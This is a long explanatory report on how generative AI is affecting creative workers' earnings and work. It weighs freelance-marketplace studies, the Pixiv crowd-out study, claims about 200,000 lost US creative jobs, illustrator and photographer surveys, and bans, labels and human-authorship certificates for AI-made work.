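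Comic artists were less affected because a comic needs a consistent style across panels. This may change, since OpenAI's latest image model can edit a picture repeatedly without changing its characters.

Artists can also choose to post less. The art site DeviantArt introduced an image generator in November 2022 and included its members' art in training data by default. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, found that digital artists who didn't use AI then published 21% fewer works, in contrast to artists who made physical crafts. Many of them may have been keeping their pictures away from the company. Hiding their art can still lose them work, because clients can't hire an illustrator whose portfolio they never see. A better way to keep their art out of training data might solve that problem, but lessons in AI wouldn't.

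### Do users earn more?

Comparing the incomes of creative workers who use AI with those of workers who do not would be misleading, because people who already earn more are more likely to use it. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,000 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. In the first round, about 20% of those earning under $50,000 used generative AI at work, compared with nearly 50% of those earning over $200,000. The technology was only two years old at the time, so few of the higher earners could have owed their salaries to it.

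An invented example shows how large the selection effect could be. Suppose that half of 200 illustrators earn £20,000 a year, the other half earn £50,000, and AI has no effect on anyone's income. If 20% of the lower earners and 50% of the higher earners use AI, users earn about £41,400 on average and non-users about £31,500.

| | Earn £20,000 | Earn £50,000 | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 20 | 50 | £41,400 |
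| Non-users | 80 | 50 | £31,500 |

In this example, AI users earn almost £10,000 more on average than non-users, even though AI has not raised their earnings. Comparisons of real creative workers are likely to be misleading in the same way, because those who can "afford the risk" of AI, as Creative Bloq put it, probably have more money to begin with.

Selection can also make AI look worse than it is. In the video study that Carnegie Mellon University describes, low-ability creators were the most likely to adopt AI at first, and high-ability creators the least. Over time, adoption fell among low-ability creators and rose among high-ability ones. Comparing users with non-users could therefore have made AI look harmful early on and helpful later, even if its effect on any given person stayed the same.

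It helps to track the same people's incomes over time. If an illustrator's income rises from £30,000 to £36,000 after she adopts AI, and a similar non-user's rises from £30,000 to £33,000, then AI might account for £3,000 of the user's increase. But this calculation can overstate AI's effect on the user's income when the two compete for work. Suppose instead that AI helps the user take a £3,000 contract from the non-user, leaving them with £33,000 and £27,000. The £6,000 gap shows how far the non-user has fallen behind, but AI has raised the user's income by only £3,000, and their combined income is unchanged.

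No published study seems to track how the incomes of creative workers who use AI compare with those of creative workers who don't. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, comes closest in design, using Gallup data that follow American employees in all kinds of work from 2023 to early 2026. But he measured how people felt about their work and productivity, not what they earned. Frequent users who trusted their leaders reported larger productivity gains. Among people who changed jobs, frequent use was associated with more burnout unless the employer had a clear plan for AI. The study does not cover freelancers. Studies of whole occupations do measure earnings, but they generally don't separate AI users from non-users.

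Most of the other evidence on income comes from companies with products to sell. May reports on Envato's November 2026 survey of creatives in 103 countries and territories. Only about one in four saw any financial gain from AI, although 87% used it at least occasionally and 58% daily. Even if that quarter is a share of all respondents and every gain went to a user, only about 29% of users would have gained. Envato sells AI tools and sponsored May's article, so it had reason to want a higher figure, which makes this one more believable.

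The figure doesn't show that AI makes no difference to income. If fees are falling, a user whose income stays the same may be doing better than she would have done without AI. To measure AI's effect on income, Envato would have needed to ask non-users the same questions and account for the selection effect. Only 13% of respondents did not use AI, so the comparison group would have been small.

In Adobe's survey of over 16,000 creators, 87% of those who use or have tried creative AI said it had accelerated the growth of their business or audience, according to eWeek. The contrast with Envato's less positive result is smaller than it looks, because an audience can grow for years without producing much income. In March 2026, 46% of the creative professionals in a smaller Adobe survey said their job opportunities had increased, and 30% said they had decreased. Almost everyone in that survey used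 AI, so the results can't show whether non-users did worse.

Freelance marketplaces are well placed to answer this question because they can compare what each freelancer earned before and after adopting AI. Contra Labs' *Creative Intelligence Report* (2026) covers both adoption and earnings, combining a survey of over 150,000 creative professionals with data from Contra's own marketplace. But Contra has a commercial interest in the "AI-native careers" that the report promotes, and its records cover only work done through Contra. If a designer moves half her existing clients to the site in the same month that she starts using AI, her earnings there will rise even though her total income hasn't changed. The large number of respondents doesn't fix this problem or the selection effect.

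### Who keeps the time saved?

AI saves some time, but estimates of how much vary widely. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports experiments in which some people wrote with an AI assistant and others without one, and the researchers rewarded either originality or technical quality. In the first experiment, people with the assistant wrote for an average of 18.6 minutes and the others for 20.6, a saving of about 10%. Those with the assistant had to read, judge and revise what it produced, and the rewards gave them a reason to do this properly.

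Creative professionals told Adobe (2026) in March that AI saved them an average of 17 hours a week. Someone who still worked 40 hours a week would be doing what used to take 57 hours, a saving of about 30%. AI probably speeds up resizing an advert for twelve websites much more than it speeds up writing a good story. But the professionals estimated their own savings, and people can easily forget time spent correcting AI output, such as half an hour fixing a badly drawn hand.

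Only 31% of them said that AI allowed them to work fewer hours, so most of the time saved must go into more or better work. Nearly three in four respondents also feared that bosses and clients would raise their demands beyond what anyone could meet, even with AI.

Who benefits first from AI depends largely on how the worker is paid. Suppose AI cuts the time a designer needs for a brochure from ten hours to seven. If she charges £40 an hour, the client's bill falls from £400 to £280. If she charges a fixed £400, she earns the same for three fewer hours of work, until the client asks for a lower price or a rival undercuts her. If she is on a salary, her employer gets three hours of her time for other work.

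Charging by the hour is particularly bad for a designer who doesn't use AI. She charges £400 for the same brochure, which is now £120 more than her rival charges, so she may lose the job. But the rival earns no more per hour than before, so AI can put non-users at a disadvantage without making users better off.

Salaried artists have described something similar. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) followed Chinese painters' views of AI over several years. By 2023 and 2024, many of the painters already considered AI unavoidable in commercial work, even if they disliked it. One said of working with AI, "I can make three per day, but my salary has barely changed." One painter's experience doesn't show what happens to salaries in general, but it fits Envato's finding. In *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, a commentary on artists' jobs, Makridis also suggests that the time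 and coordination required could increase before pay adjusts.

Platforms can gain from AI even when the creators who sell on them don't. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) models a market for creative goods in which the effect on human creators depends on how much cheaper and better AI makes production. One possible result is congestion, where buyers have more to search through. Suppose a stock-image site sells 1,000 pictures a month from a collection of 10,000. AI doubles the collection to 20,000, and sales rise by 20% to 1,200. If sales are spread evenly across pictures, an artist who doubled her collection from 100 pictures to 200 goes from ten sales a month to twelve, while an artist who still has 100 drops from ten to six.

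Workers are least likely to keep the savings from AI where many people compete for each job, because a client can usually find someone who will charge less. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) is based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers who use generative AI. Such freelancers look for clients in wealthier countries, and there isn't nearly enough work for everyone who wants it. The paper calls their situation an "adoption bind". A freelancer who gives up AI could end up slower than her rivals, but clients may still use the same tools instead of hiring her even if she keeps using it.

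## Is the work going to rivals who use AI, or to no one?

Both are probably happening, but the best evidence on paid work suggests that clients are buying less of what generative AI does well, especially routine writing. Most of the evidence that rivals who use AI harm non-users comes from an art-sharing site, where artists compete more for attention than for contracts. The two effects are hard to separate because few studies record which workers used AI.

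Whether learning AI would protect a non-user depends on where the work is going. Marta could use AI to win back a cover from a faster rival, but not one that the publisher now generates itself.

### What learning AI could win back

In an invented market, two groups of illustrators, one that uses AI and one that doesn't, used to split 100 commissions a year equally. Clients now do 30 of these jobs themselves, and the table shows two ways the groups might split the remaining 70.

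| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 50 |
| Even split of the remaining 70 | 35 (down 30%) | 35 (down 30%) |
| Uneven split of the remaining 70 | 42 (down 16%) | 28 (down 44%) |

If the remaining work is split evenly between AI users and non-users, there is no divide between them, but both groups have lost 30% of their work. A non-user who learned AI would win no work back and would lose the time she spent learning. If the split is uneven, non-users have lost 22 commissions. Clients now do 15 of these themselves, and rivals who use AI took the other 7.

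Even then, learning AI would recover only part of the loss. In a group of five users and five non-users who each started with ten commissions, users might now average 8.4 and non-users 5.6. One non-user who learned AI could hope for about eight. But if all five learned it, all ten illustrators would average seven, because the total would still be 70. Learning AI would therefore help one non-user more than it would help illustrators as a group.

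### Freelance marketplaces

Clients post short remote jobs on online marketplaces such as Upwork, and freelancers apply for them. Clients there can change their habits much faster than an employer can change its staff, so any effect of AI should show up early.

Most studies of these marketplaces use a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much an outcome changed for a group that a new technology affects, such as writers after the release of ChatGPT, and subtract the change over the same period for a group it affects much less. The result estimates the technology's effect, provided that the two groups would have followed similar trends without it.

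*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) applied this method to the work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers between January 2022 and April 2023. After ChatGPT was released, writers, editors and proofreaders got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, relative to freelancers in less affected occupations. The image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney had almost the same effect on designers, image editors and artists, who got 2.1% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the two results involve different trades and technologies released months apart, and the affected and less affected freelancers had followed similar trends beforehand.

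The percentages look small partly because most freelancers get little work on Upwork. They earned about $200 a month on average and started a job only once every two to three months. A writer's chance of starting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its previous level.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) found in *Who Is AI Replacing?* that clients' job postings for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to postings for jobs that depend more on manual skill. Image-related postings fell by 17% after image generators arrived. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) breaks down their results by trade, with declines of 30% for writing, 21% for software and web development, and 10% for engineering. A general slump would not obviously explain why the decline was three times as large for writing as for engineering.

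These are relative falls, so the total amount of work may have shrunk less. For example, if postings for manual jobs rose from 100 to 110 while postings for writing jobs fell from 100 to 87, the relative fall would be about 21%, even though clients posted only 13% fewer writing jobs.

The number of postings is useful evidence of displacement because it doesn't depend on which freelancer gets the job. The job histories that Hui and colleagues used have a similar advantage, because work that passes from one writer to another doesn't change the average for all writers.

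Neither measure is perfect. A client who used to post four jobs of ten articles each might now post one job of forty, because a single writer with AI can manage them all. Postings would fall by three-quarters while the number of articles stayed the same, and the writer with AI would have taken work from up to three others. Hui and colleagues also couldn't tell whether clients offered fewer jobs or freelancers sought fewer. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises another study, in which freelancers applied for fewer jobs after generative AI arrived and some left the platform.

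*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) also found a substantial loss of demand in the parts of the freelance market that ChatGPT affected. An early study in the 2025 review found that the number of writing and translation jobs fell faster than the number of freelancers looking for them.

When clients use AI instead of hiring freelancers, competition for the remaining jobs can increase. If 500 freelancers compete for 100 jobs, there are five for each job. If 30 jobs then disappear and 50 freelancers leave, there are more than six. The journal version of *Who Is AI Replacing?* found that the fall in job postings increased competition among freelancers. A non-user who once found enough work despite being slightly slower than her rivals may now lose jobs to them.

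### The latest figures from Upwork

Those studies all cover the first months or years of generative AI. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), which is much more recent, reports that content-writing postings on Upwork fell over two years at more than twice the rate of postings overall. Content writing was also a particularly common use of ChatGPT. People used ChatGPT less often for tasks that need specialised production or implementation, and these tasks may continue to provide more work for freelancers.

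This overlap between what people do with ChatGPT and what clients have stopped buying is a strong hint of displacement, but it doesn't prove that the clients who stopped buying the work now use ChatGPT to do it. A company might have moved its blog to a marketing agency, or dropped it because too few people read it. Postings also fell across Upwork as a whole, so AI writing can't be the only thing that changed.

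Creative production made up a growing share of postings for AI-related work, while the share for AI-generated written content fell. Some clients who once paid a freelancer to write with a chatbot may have realised they could use the chatbot themselves. If so, a copywriter who learned to use AI in 2023 may have gained only a short-lived advantage. A video editor who learned AI tools may have done better, since clients still seem to want help with production. But a growing share of AI-related postings doesn't necessarily mean more jobs.

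### Did experience protect freelancers?

In the Upwork study, Hui and colleagues found no clear evidence that a good record reduced freelancers' losses. They looked at past jobs and earnings, the skill level of previous work, success rates, hourly rates, and the "Top Rated" badge that Upwork gives to some freelancers. The most successful freelancers may even have lost more, although many of the estimates were too uncertain to be sure.

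Hui and colleagues suggest several reasons why top freelancers fared worse. They may do jobs that AI can replace more easily. They also charged more and didn't cut their prices much, so their clients may have been more drawn to a cheap substitute. Or less successful freelancers may have adopted AI sooner and gained more from it. Only this last explanation involves competition from freelancers who use AI. It fits Doshi and Hauser's experiment, in which weaker writers gained the most from AI's ideas, but the Upwork data don't show who used AI.

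Skill did matter in other parts of the market. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* describes a study by Teutloff and colleagues (2025), which found that demand fell for work that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, and fell most for short jobs. In work that AI complements, such as programming machine-learning systems, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices.

Stephany (2026) argues in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* that workers with standardised skills face the most difficulty, while people with complex expertise can use AI to increase their value. This may explain why experience helped in some studies and not in others. Having 300 five-star reviews for simple logos doesn't help a designer with a client who no longer wants to pay for a simple logo. A designer who can work out why a hospital's signs confuse visitors offers something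 the client would struggle to ask a chatbot for.

### Rivals on Pixiv

The best evidence of harm from rivals comes from Kim, Jin and Lee's study of the Japanese art site Pixiv, *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* They tested whether AI-generated pictures on the site partly caused the drop in posts by illustrators who didn't adopt AI as a main tool.

Many illustrators on Pixiv draw characters from existing franchises, such as Pokémon. Some franchises received far more AI-generated pictures than others, and illustrators who worked on those franchises cut back their posts more. General gloom about AI alone should have reduced posts more evenly across franchises.

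The test can't completely rule out that fans were making their own pictures, because the franchises with the most AI-generated pictures on Pixiv are probably also the ones for which fans most often generate pictures at home. If fans were doing this, some of the audience an illustrator lost would not have moved to anyone else on the site.

More exposed illustrators also avoided the tags that AI-generated posts used most and drew characters from a wider range of franchises. Drawing from more franchises spreads the risk, but if an illustrator has spent years attracting Pokémon fans, some of them may not care about her pictures of other characters.

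The rivals on Pixiv could include people who had never drawn and could now post a picture by describing it, as well as illustrators who learned AI. A traditional illustrator who switched to AI would be joining the most crowded part of the site, and might lose the followers who liked her hand-drawn work. Kim, Jin and Lee show that AI-generated pictures hurt non-adopters, but not that adopting AI would have prevented that harm.

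### Artists' pay and employment

Marketplaces and art sites cover only part of creative work. Makridis looked for effects across American artistic occupations from 2017 to 2024 by comparing those more exposed to language models with those less exposed. He used two official surveys, one of employers and one of households. The household survey also covers self-employed people.

One study found no clear fall in artists' earnings through 2023, and some estimates were slightly positive. Jobs in the more exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023 in some versions of the analysis, but not in others. Working hours changed more clearly than earnings, which could mean that artists were spending more time on the same work.

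Average earnings can rise even when people lose work. If four illustrators earn $20,000 each and four earn $40,000, the average is $30,000. If two of the lower earners then leave the field, the average for the remaining six rises to about $33,300, although nobody has had a raise. Employment can therefore fall before average pay does, or without average pay falling at all.

Makridis's results are evidence against a large early loss of income across artistic occupations. But they are compatible with a large divide between users and non-users, because a transfer of income from non-users to users would leave the average unchanged.

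His measure of exposure also suits writers better than illustrators, because it concerns language models rather than image generators. The earnings results end in 2023, when both kinds of model were far weaker than they are now.

*Economic state of creative professions*, a study by the software vendor Adobe using official data, found that median pay in five of nine creative occupations lost purchasing power between 2015 and 2025. Most of that decade came before ChatGPT, so the figure mainly shows that many creative workers were under financial pressure for other reasons.

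### The 200,000 lost American jobs

The claim that AI has eliminated 200,000 creative and media jobs in the United States goes back to a post by the economics writer Joseph Politano, *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (2026). Politano calculated that creative industries had lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, including about 50,000 in the past year. He found no comparable stretch of losses in modern American media employment outside recessions.

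Politano put a question mark in his title and considers it "extremely difficult" to prove how many of the losses are due to AI. Two days later, Wilkins reported the figure under a headline that blamed AI for eviscerating creative industries. The underlying Bureau of Labor Statistics data show how many jobs there are, but not why they disappear.

Nearly half of the losses were in film and sound recording. Film and television alone lost more than 100,000 jobs, almost a third of the industry's total. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026) dates the peak in film and video employment to October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out and four years before the AI-generated *Sanxingdui* reached cinemas, so AI can hardly have started the decline. Axios (2026) points instead to the end of the streaming boom, mergers, and productions leaving the United States.

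Written publishing lost another 70,000 jobs or more. Newspapers and magazines had been cutting staff for decades, although AI could have deepened the recent cuts. This leaves very roughly 30,000 lost jobs in the other creative industries Politano counted, including broadcasting and graphic design. These recent losses are harder to explain by an old trend.

For Politano, the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every part of the digital arts is losing jobs while live entertainment is growing. This is suggestive, but the end of the streaming boom and audiences' move from television to videos by social media creators would also hurt film crews and not concert halls.

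The timing is another reason to doubt that AI has been the main cause throughout. If it had been, losses would probably have grown as generative models improved enormously, but they have stayed at around 50,000 a year. Losses have accelerated in recent months, which would fit a growing role for AI, but a few months is too short a period to tell.

Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) contradicts Wilkins's headline. It found that California had lost about 114,000 creative jobs, or 14%, since late 2022, but "Not Because of AI". Employment fell by 29.6% in film, television and sound and by 33.8% in traditional media. The concentration of losses in these sectors suggests that other causes were more important. But proving that AI eliminated no jobs is about as hard as proving that it eliminated 200,000, particularly since media companies have reasons to hide their use of it. According to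 Politano, they fear both a public backlash and losing the legal basis for their copyrights.

AI probably explains a minority of the 200,000 job losses, and any more precise share would be a guess. The total also doesn't show whether workers lost out to rivals or their clients stopped commissioning the work. It includes a film editor whose studio closes, whether or not she used AI. Because it comes from payroll figures, it leaves out a freelance illustrator who loses half her commissions.

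### What illustrators and photographers report

British trade bodies have asked creative workers whether they have lost work to AI. In the Association of Illustrators' autumn 2026 survey, 46% of 549 respondents had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32% in 2025, 李 reports. In January, the Association of Photographers found that 58% of its respondents had lost work to generative AI, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI*.

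| | Illustrators | Photographers |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 549 | About 600 |
| Lost work | 46%, because a client chose AI | 58%, to generative AI |
| Income over the year | Fell for more than half | Rose by 10% |
| Size of losses | At least £2,500 for more than half of those who could estimate it | About £35,000 on average |

The illustrators' question comes closer to measuring displacement because it mentions the client's choice. But an illustrator may not know what happened after a client stopped replying. The client could have generated the picture, hired a cheaper rival who used AI, or cancelled the project. Even if the book later appears with a picture that looks AI-generated, she can't tell whether the client or a rival made it.

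Both surveys probably attracted people who had lost work. In its survey invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the Association of Illustrators said the results would support campaigning and asked people to share the link. It also invited illustrators whom AI had not affected, but they had less reason to spend ten minutes on the survey.

About 600 of the estimated 3,000 members of the photographers' association replied, and roughly 350 of them had lost work to AI. Even if no other member had, the share across the association would be 12%, or about one in eight, and it would be 92% if every other member had. Neither extreme is likely.

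According to Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years*, the share of photographers who had lost work rose from 30% in September 2024 to 58% in February 2025, and was still around 58% a year later. The increase among illustrators, from 32% to 46%, is more recent. The illustrators' report also drew on a 2025 survey of 5,000 people. If the 32% came from that survey, a different mix of respondents could explain part of the rise.

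In an earlier Society of Authors survey of 787 members, a quarter of the illustrators and a third of the translators had lost work by early 2024, according to The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*. Translators were more likely than the society's other members to use AI. Using the tools evidently didn't protect translators as a group, though those who used them may have done better than those who didn't.

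Estimates of lost income are less reliable. PetaPixel gives the photographers' total loss as both £1,012 million and $1.4 million, so the first figure must be a misprint for £1.012 million. Dividing that by the average loss of £34,900 suggests the average is based on only 29 of the roughly 350 people who reported losing work. Photographers are most likely to know the value of a large, obvious loss, such as a catalogue they used to shoot every year, so the average for everyone who lost work could be much lower.

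Among illustrators who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the loss, 40% put it at £5,000 or more over the past year, and almost a quarter at £10,000 or more. Nearly half had lost less than £2,500, though even that could be several months' rent for an illustrator who lives on small commissions.

AI also seems to have changed the terms of the work that clients still commission. In the illustrators' survey, 31% were under pressure to accept lower fees and 27% had to meet shorter deadlines. The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds* reports that AI is changing how clients structure and value commissions, as well as how many they offer. Illustrators who use AI may cope better with lower fees and shorter deadlines, so AI could be displacing more illustrators while also widening the gap between those who use it and those who don't.

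Losses were more common among illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalised group (60%) than among other respondents (36%). These figures imply that about two in five respondents placed themselves in such a group. If marginalised illustrators use AI less, that might explain part of the difference, but the question was about clients choosing AI, which would affect illustrators who use it too. Marginalised illustrators may also depend more on small clients, who have the most to gain from a cheap picture.

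Corrêa de Brito (2026) reports in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (roughly, "Almost half of British illustrators, including comic artists, have already lost work") that comic artists have lost work as well, and that some clients have hired them to redraw or improve AI-generated art. On Pixiv, comics had been less affected than single illustrations, but Japanese artists' posts are very different from British clients' commissions.

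Some writers lose income without losing their main work. In the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 39% of published novelists said generative AI had already reduced their income, for example because they had lost other work that helped fund their writing. A novelist could keep her publisher but be unable to afford to write her next book because a company no longer pays her to write brochures.

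### Why the surveys look worse than the statistics

A large share of people can lose work without the total amount of work falling much. If 100 illustrators have 20 commissions each and 46 of them lose one, 46% will report a loss, but the total will fall by 2.3%, from 2,000 to 1,954. If each of the 46 loses ten, 46% will still report a loss, but the total will fall by 23%. The surveys are therefore better evidence that AI's effects are widespread than that they are large.

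People can also replace the work they lose, which may be how photographers' income rose by 10% in a year when most respondents had lost jobs to AI. Some photographers may also have left the profession and stopped answering its surveys, which would raise the average. But the photographers licensed 65% fewer commissioned images, so the rise in income is hard to explain unless they charged more per image or earned more in other ways.

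Freelancers are likely to feel the effects of generative AI before employees do. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, Hui and colleagues explain that ordinary jobs combine many tasks and that employment contracts adjust slowly. If a bank's marketing manager starts generating icons for the website, the bank's own designer still has other work and keeps her salary, but the freelancer who used to draw the icons loses the whole commission.

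The evidence also covers different years, since Makridis's earnings results stop in 2023 and the illustrators were describing 2026. The simplest reading is that many freelancers have lost some work to AI and a smaller number have lost a great deal, but that these losses were too small or too recent to lower artists' average pay in the official data. This reading is consistent with both the surveys and the statistics, although the surveys probably exaggerate how common the losses are.

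### Which studies record AI use?

Most of this evidence can't reveal whether users kept more of the remaining work, because it doesn't identify them.

| Evidence | What it measures | Does it record the worker's use of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Upwork freelancers' jobs and earnings | No |
| Demirci and colleagues | Clients' job postings | No |
| *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* | Posts and bookmarks on Pixiv | Partly: it separates out people who use AI as a main tool |
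| Makridis | Artists' earnings and employment | Only in separate data on job satisfaction and burnout |
| Trade-body surveys | Work that respondents think they lost | No breakdown reported |
| *Using the Tool That Replaces You* | Freelancers' accounts of their work | Yes, for 30 people |

In a small set of interviews with Bangladeshi freelancers, 13 of the 21 who used generative AI in their work said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for human freelancers. Only three of the nine non-users said so. One of the users, a graphic designer and video editor, said that a logo that once took three to five days now takes at most 15 minutes, and that many people are losing their jobs as a result.

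The sample is so small that the difference between users and non-users could be due to chance. Users may also notice replacement more because they know what the tools can do, or because AI is especially common in trades such as design, where 10 of the 11 freelancers used it. And the freelancers were describing the market, not necessarily their own losses. Still, if rivals with AI were the main threat, one would expect non-users to be more worried than users. The users' answers fit a market in which clients need fewer people. So does Envato's finding, reported by May, that only one in four creatives gains financially from AI.

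## Can working without AI be an advantage?

Working without generative AI is an advantage in some markets, mainly at fan conventions, in parts of publishing and among people who buy directly from the maker. But most bans apply to AI-generated work rather than to people who use AI. An illustrator who paints by hand and writes her invoices with a chatbot is usually as welcome as someone who never uses AI. Audiences often say they prefer human work, but there is much less evidence that they pay more for it.

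### Conventions, awards and music

San Diego Comic-Con, a large pop-culture convention, has an art show where visitors can buy drawings, paintings and sculptures. According to Comic-Con (2025), artists could exhibit AI-generated work at that year's show if they labelled it, didn't sell it, and named any artist whose style they had asked the AI to use. 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback* reports that the organisers changed this policy after a backlash from artists. According to Cartoon Brew, the show now bans any work made partly or wholly by AI, and its coordinator decides doubtful cases.

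The old rule already prohibited sales of AI art, so the ban didn't take buyers away from AI users. It mainly freed wall space and visitors' attention for other artists. The show is also small. In 2024, 116 artists sold just over 900 items, or about eight each, at a convention with more than 135,000 visitors.

Artist alleys, where artists sell prints and merchandise from their own tables, probably matter more to people who make a living at conventions. Los Angeles Comic Con's *Artist Alley AI Policy* bans work made "in whole or in significant part" with generative AI. An artist who breaks the rule may get one written warning, and a second violation can mean removal without a refund. Animation Magazine's *San Diego Comic-Con Bans AI from Art Show* (2026) lists GalaxyCon, Dragon Con and Emerald City Comic Con among other conventions that have acted against AI art. Because the rules are worded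 differently, an artist who painted a dragon but let Photoshop generate the sky would break San Diego's rule but perhaps not Los Angeles's.

The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA) has a stricter rule for its Nebula Awards. In December 2025 it declared works written wholly by a language model ineligible, then extended the ban the same day to works written partly by one, according to SFWA's *AMENDED RULES for the Nebula Awards* (2025). SFWA's *Advocacy Corner* (2026) explains that an author can't use a language model to draft text, change its tone or rewrite passages. Spellcheckers and database searches are generally acceptable.

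The Nebula rules also disqualify works whose authors used a language model "at any point during the writing process". It is unclear whether this covers research, such as asking a chatbot how to sail a ship, so a novelist who never uses AI is safer than one who uses it only for research. However, SFWA relies on authors' good faith and accepts that nobody can perfectly determine who used AI, so a dishonest author might well avoid disqualification.

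For films released in 2026, the Academy's *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) restricts the acting awards to roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" and the writing awards to human-authored screenplays. The Academy can also ask film-makers for more information about their use of AI. It announced no similar restriction for visual effects, so the rules protect actors and screenwriters more than the artists who make digital sets. *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, in which Grimes speaks her part but software renders her likeness, would be hard to judge under the acting rule. Few people win an Oscar, but a studio that hopes for a nomination now has a reason to hire a human screenwriter.

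Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from musicians, banned music made wholly or substantially with AI in January 2026. Side-Line's *Bandcamp bans AI music uploads with new generative AI policy* reports that the site may remove music on suspicion alone. According to Blunt Magazine, Bandcamp also asks users to report tracks that seem AI-generated. Such reports make the ban easier to enforce, but a mistaken one could cause trouble for a musician who has never used AI.

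One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that publishing clients strongly enforced their bans on AI, while advertising clients were less concerned.

### Labels on games

The game store Steam labels AI-generated content instead of banning it. Developers must complete the *Content Survey* from Valve, Steam's owner, before they can sell a game there. The survey covers content they made with AI during development and content that AI generates during play. In January 2026 Valve narrowed the disclosure requirement to marketing materials and content that players see or hear, according to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*. A studio that uses AI to help write code but draws all its art by hand probably needs no label.

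CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) describes a community analysis of 63,600 games. Of those released in October 2026, 49.9% disclosed AI-generated content, up from 1.7% when Valve introduced its disclosure rule in January 2024. Some early developers may have used AI without disclosing it. But Valve later narrowed the rule, which should have reduced disclosures, so much of the growth is probably real.

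Now that half of new games carry the AI disclosure label, a studio might stand out by not having it. But Steam has no label for human-made games, so a player can't tell whether an unlabelled game was made without AI or its developer failed to disclose it. Valve's reviewers check the disclosures before release, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026), but they might not recognise a well-made AI-generated texture.

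Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, compares Steam's AI disclosure label to a scarlet letter and believes it makes success much harder for developers (Koselke, 2026, *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*). Sweeney runs a competing store, which had no comparable label in November 2025.

The evidence for his claim is weak so far. Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, searched negative reviews for words such as "generative", "stolen" and "lazy". The rate of such words was 22.3% for labelled games and 17.2% for unlabelled ones. This difference could easily be due to chance, because they compared 70 labelled games with only 19 unlabelled ones. The rate for unlabelled games is fairly high because players also call games lazy when nobody used AI.

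Reviews are a poor measure of lost sales because someone who sees the label and decides not to buy the game is unlikely to review it.

*Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) reports developers' complaints that the AI label attracts negative reviews however little AI they used. Developers who disclose only some of their AI use get no credit for it if players spot AI elsewhere in the game. Disclosing more than necessary can also backfire. *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI* describes an angry reaction to a remake whose developer disclosed some AI use, although the finished content was supposedly "human-crafted" and so may not have needed a label.

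### Human-made certificates

Clients can't assume that a creative worker who doesn't mention AI has worked without it. May reports that in Envato's latest survey, more than half of AI users had used AI on key client work without telling the client. Since 87% of respondents used AI, that is more than two in five of all respondents.

Hidden AI use can harm non-users even when clients value human work. Suppose a client would pay £600 for a picture she knows an illustrator painted by hand, but only £300 for an AI-generated one. If half the pictures sold as hand-painted are secretly AI-generated, and she can't tell which, a picture sold as hand-painted is worth £450 to her on average. An honest illustrator who needs £500 to cover her time will turn the job down at that price, while someone who generates the picture in an hour will accept it. The client may then have fewer human-made pictures to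 choose from.

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, tries to solve this problem by certifying books as human-authored. According to SFWA, the guild allows "de minimis" use of AI, meaning use too small to matter. The certificate therefore concerns who wrote the book, and its author may still have used AI in a minor way.

Any certifier has to decide what to accept as proof, and each option has a weakness:

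- **A signed statement** is cheap, but it deters liars only if they risk losing something, such as a contract or their reputation.
- **Drafts, sketches or a recording** are harder to fake. But a writer can retype text from a chatbot on another screen, and a film of someone painting doesn't show where the composition came from.
- **Detection software** is quick, but it can wrongly accuse people.

*AI Could Have Written This* (Sarkar, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which AI detectors misclassified over 60% of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written, compared with 5% of those by native speakers. Detectors may have improved since, but even a fairly good one can produce many false accusations when most people are honest.

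Suppose 1,000 writers enter a competition and 100 of them used AI. A detector flags 90 of those 100, but it also flags 5% of the 900 who didn't use AI, or 45 people. A third of the flagged writers then didn't use AI. If the detector wrongly flagged 60% of the 900 instead, that would be 540 people, or 86% of everyone flagged. A competition for people writing in their second language could be much closer to the second case.

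A completely reliable certificate of human authorship would help a writer whose readers already care whether a person wrote the book. It would not make other readers care, and it would not show that the book is good.

### Does the label change how people judge the work?

People often like AI's work at least as much as a human's when they don't know who made it, as many judges did in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's writing contest. Sarkar cites similar results for poetry, and research showing that people reverse their judgement of a work when they learn that AI made it. Much of the advantage of human work therefore seems to come from people's beliefs about who made it rather than from visible differences in the work.

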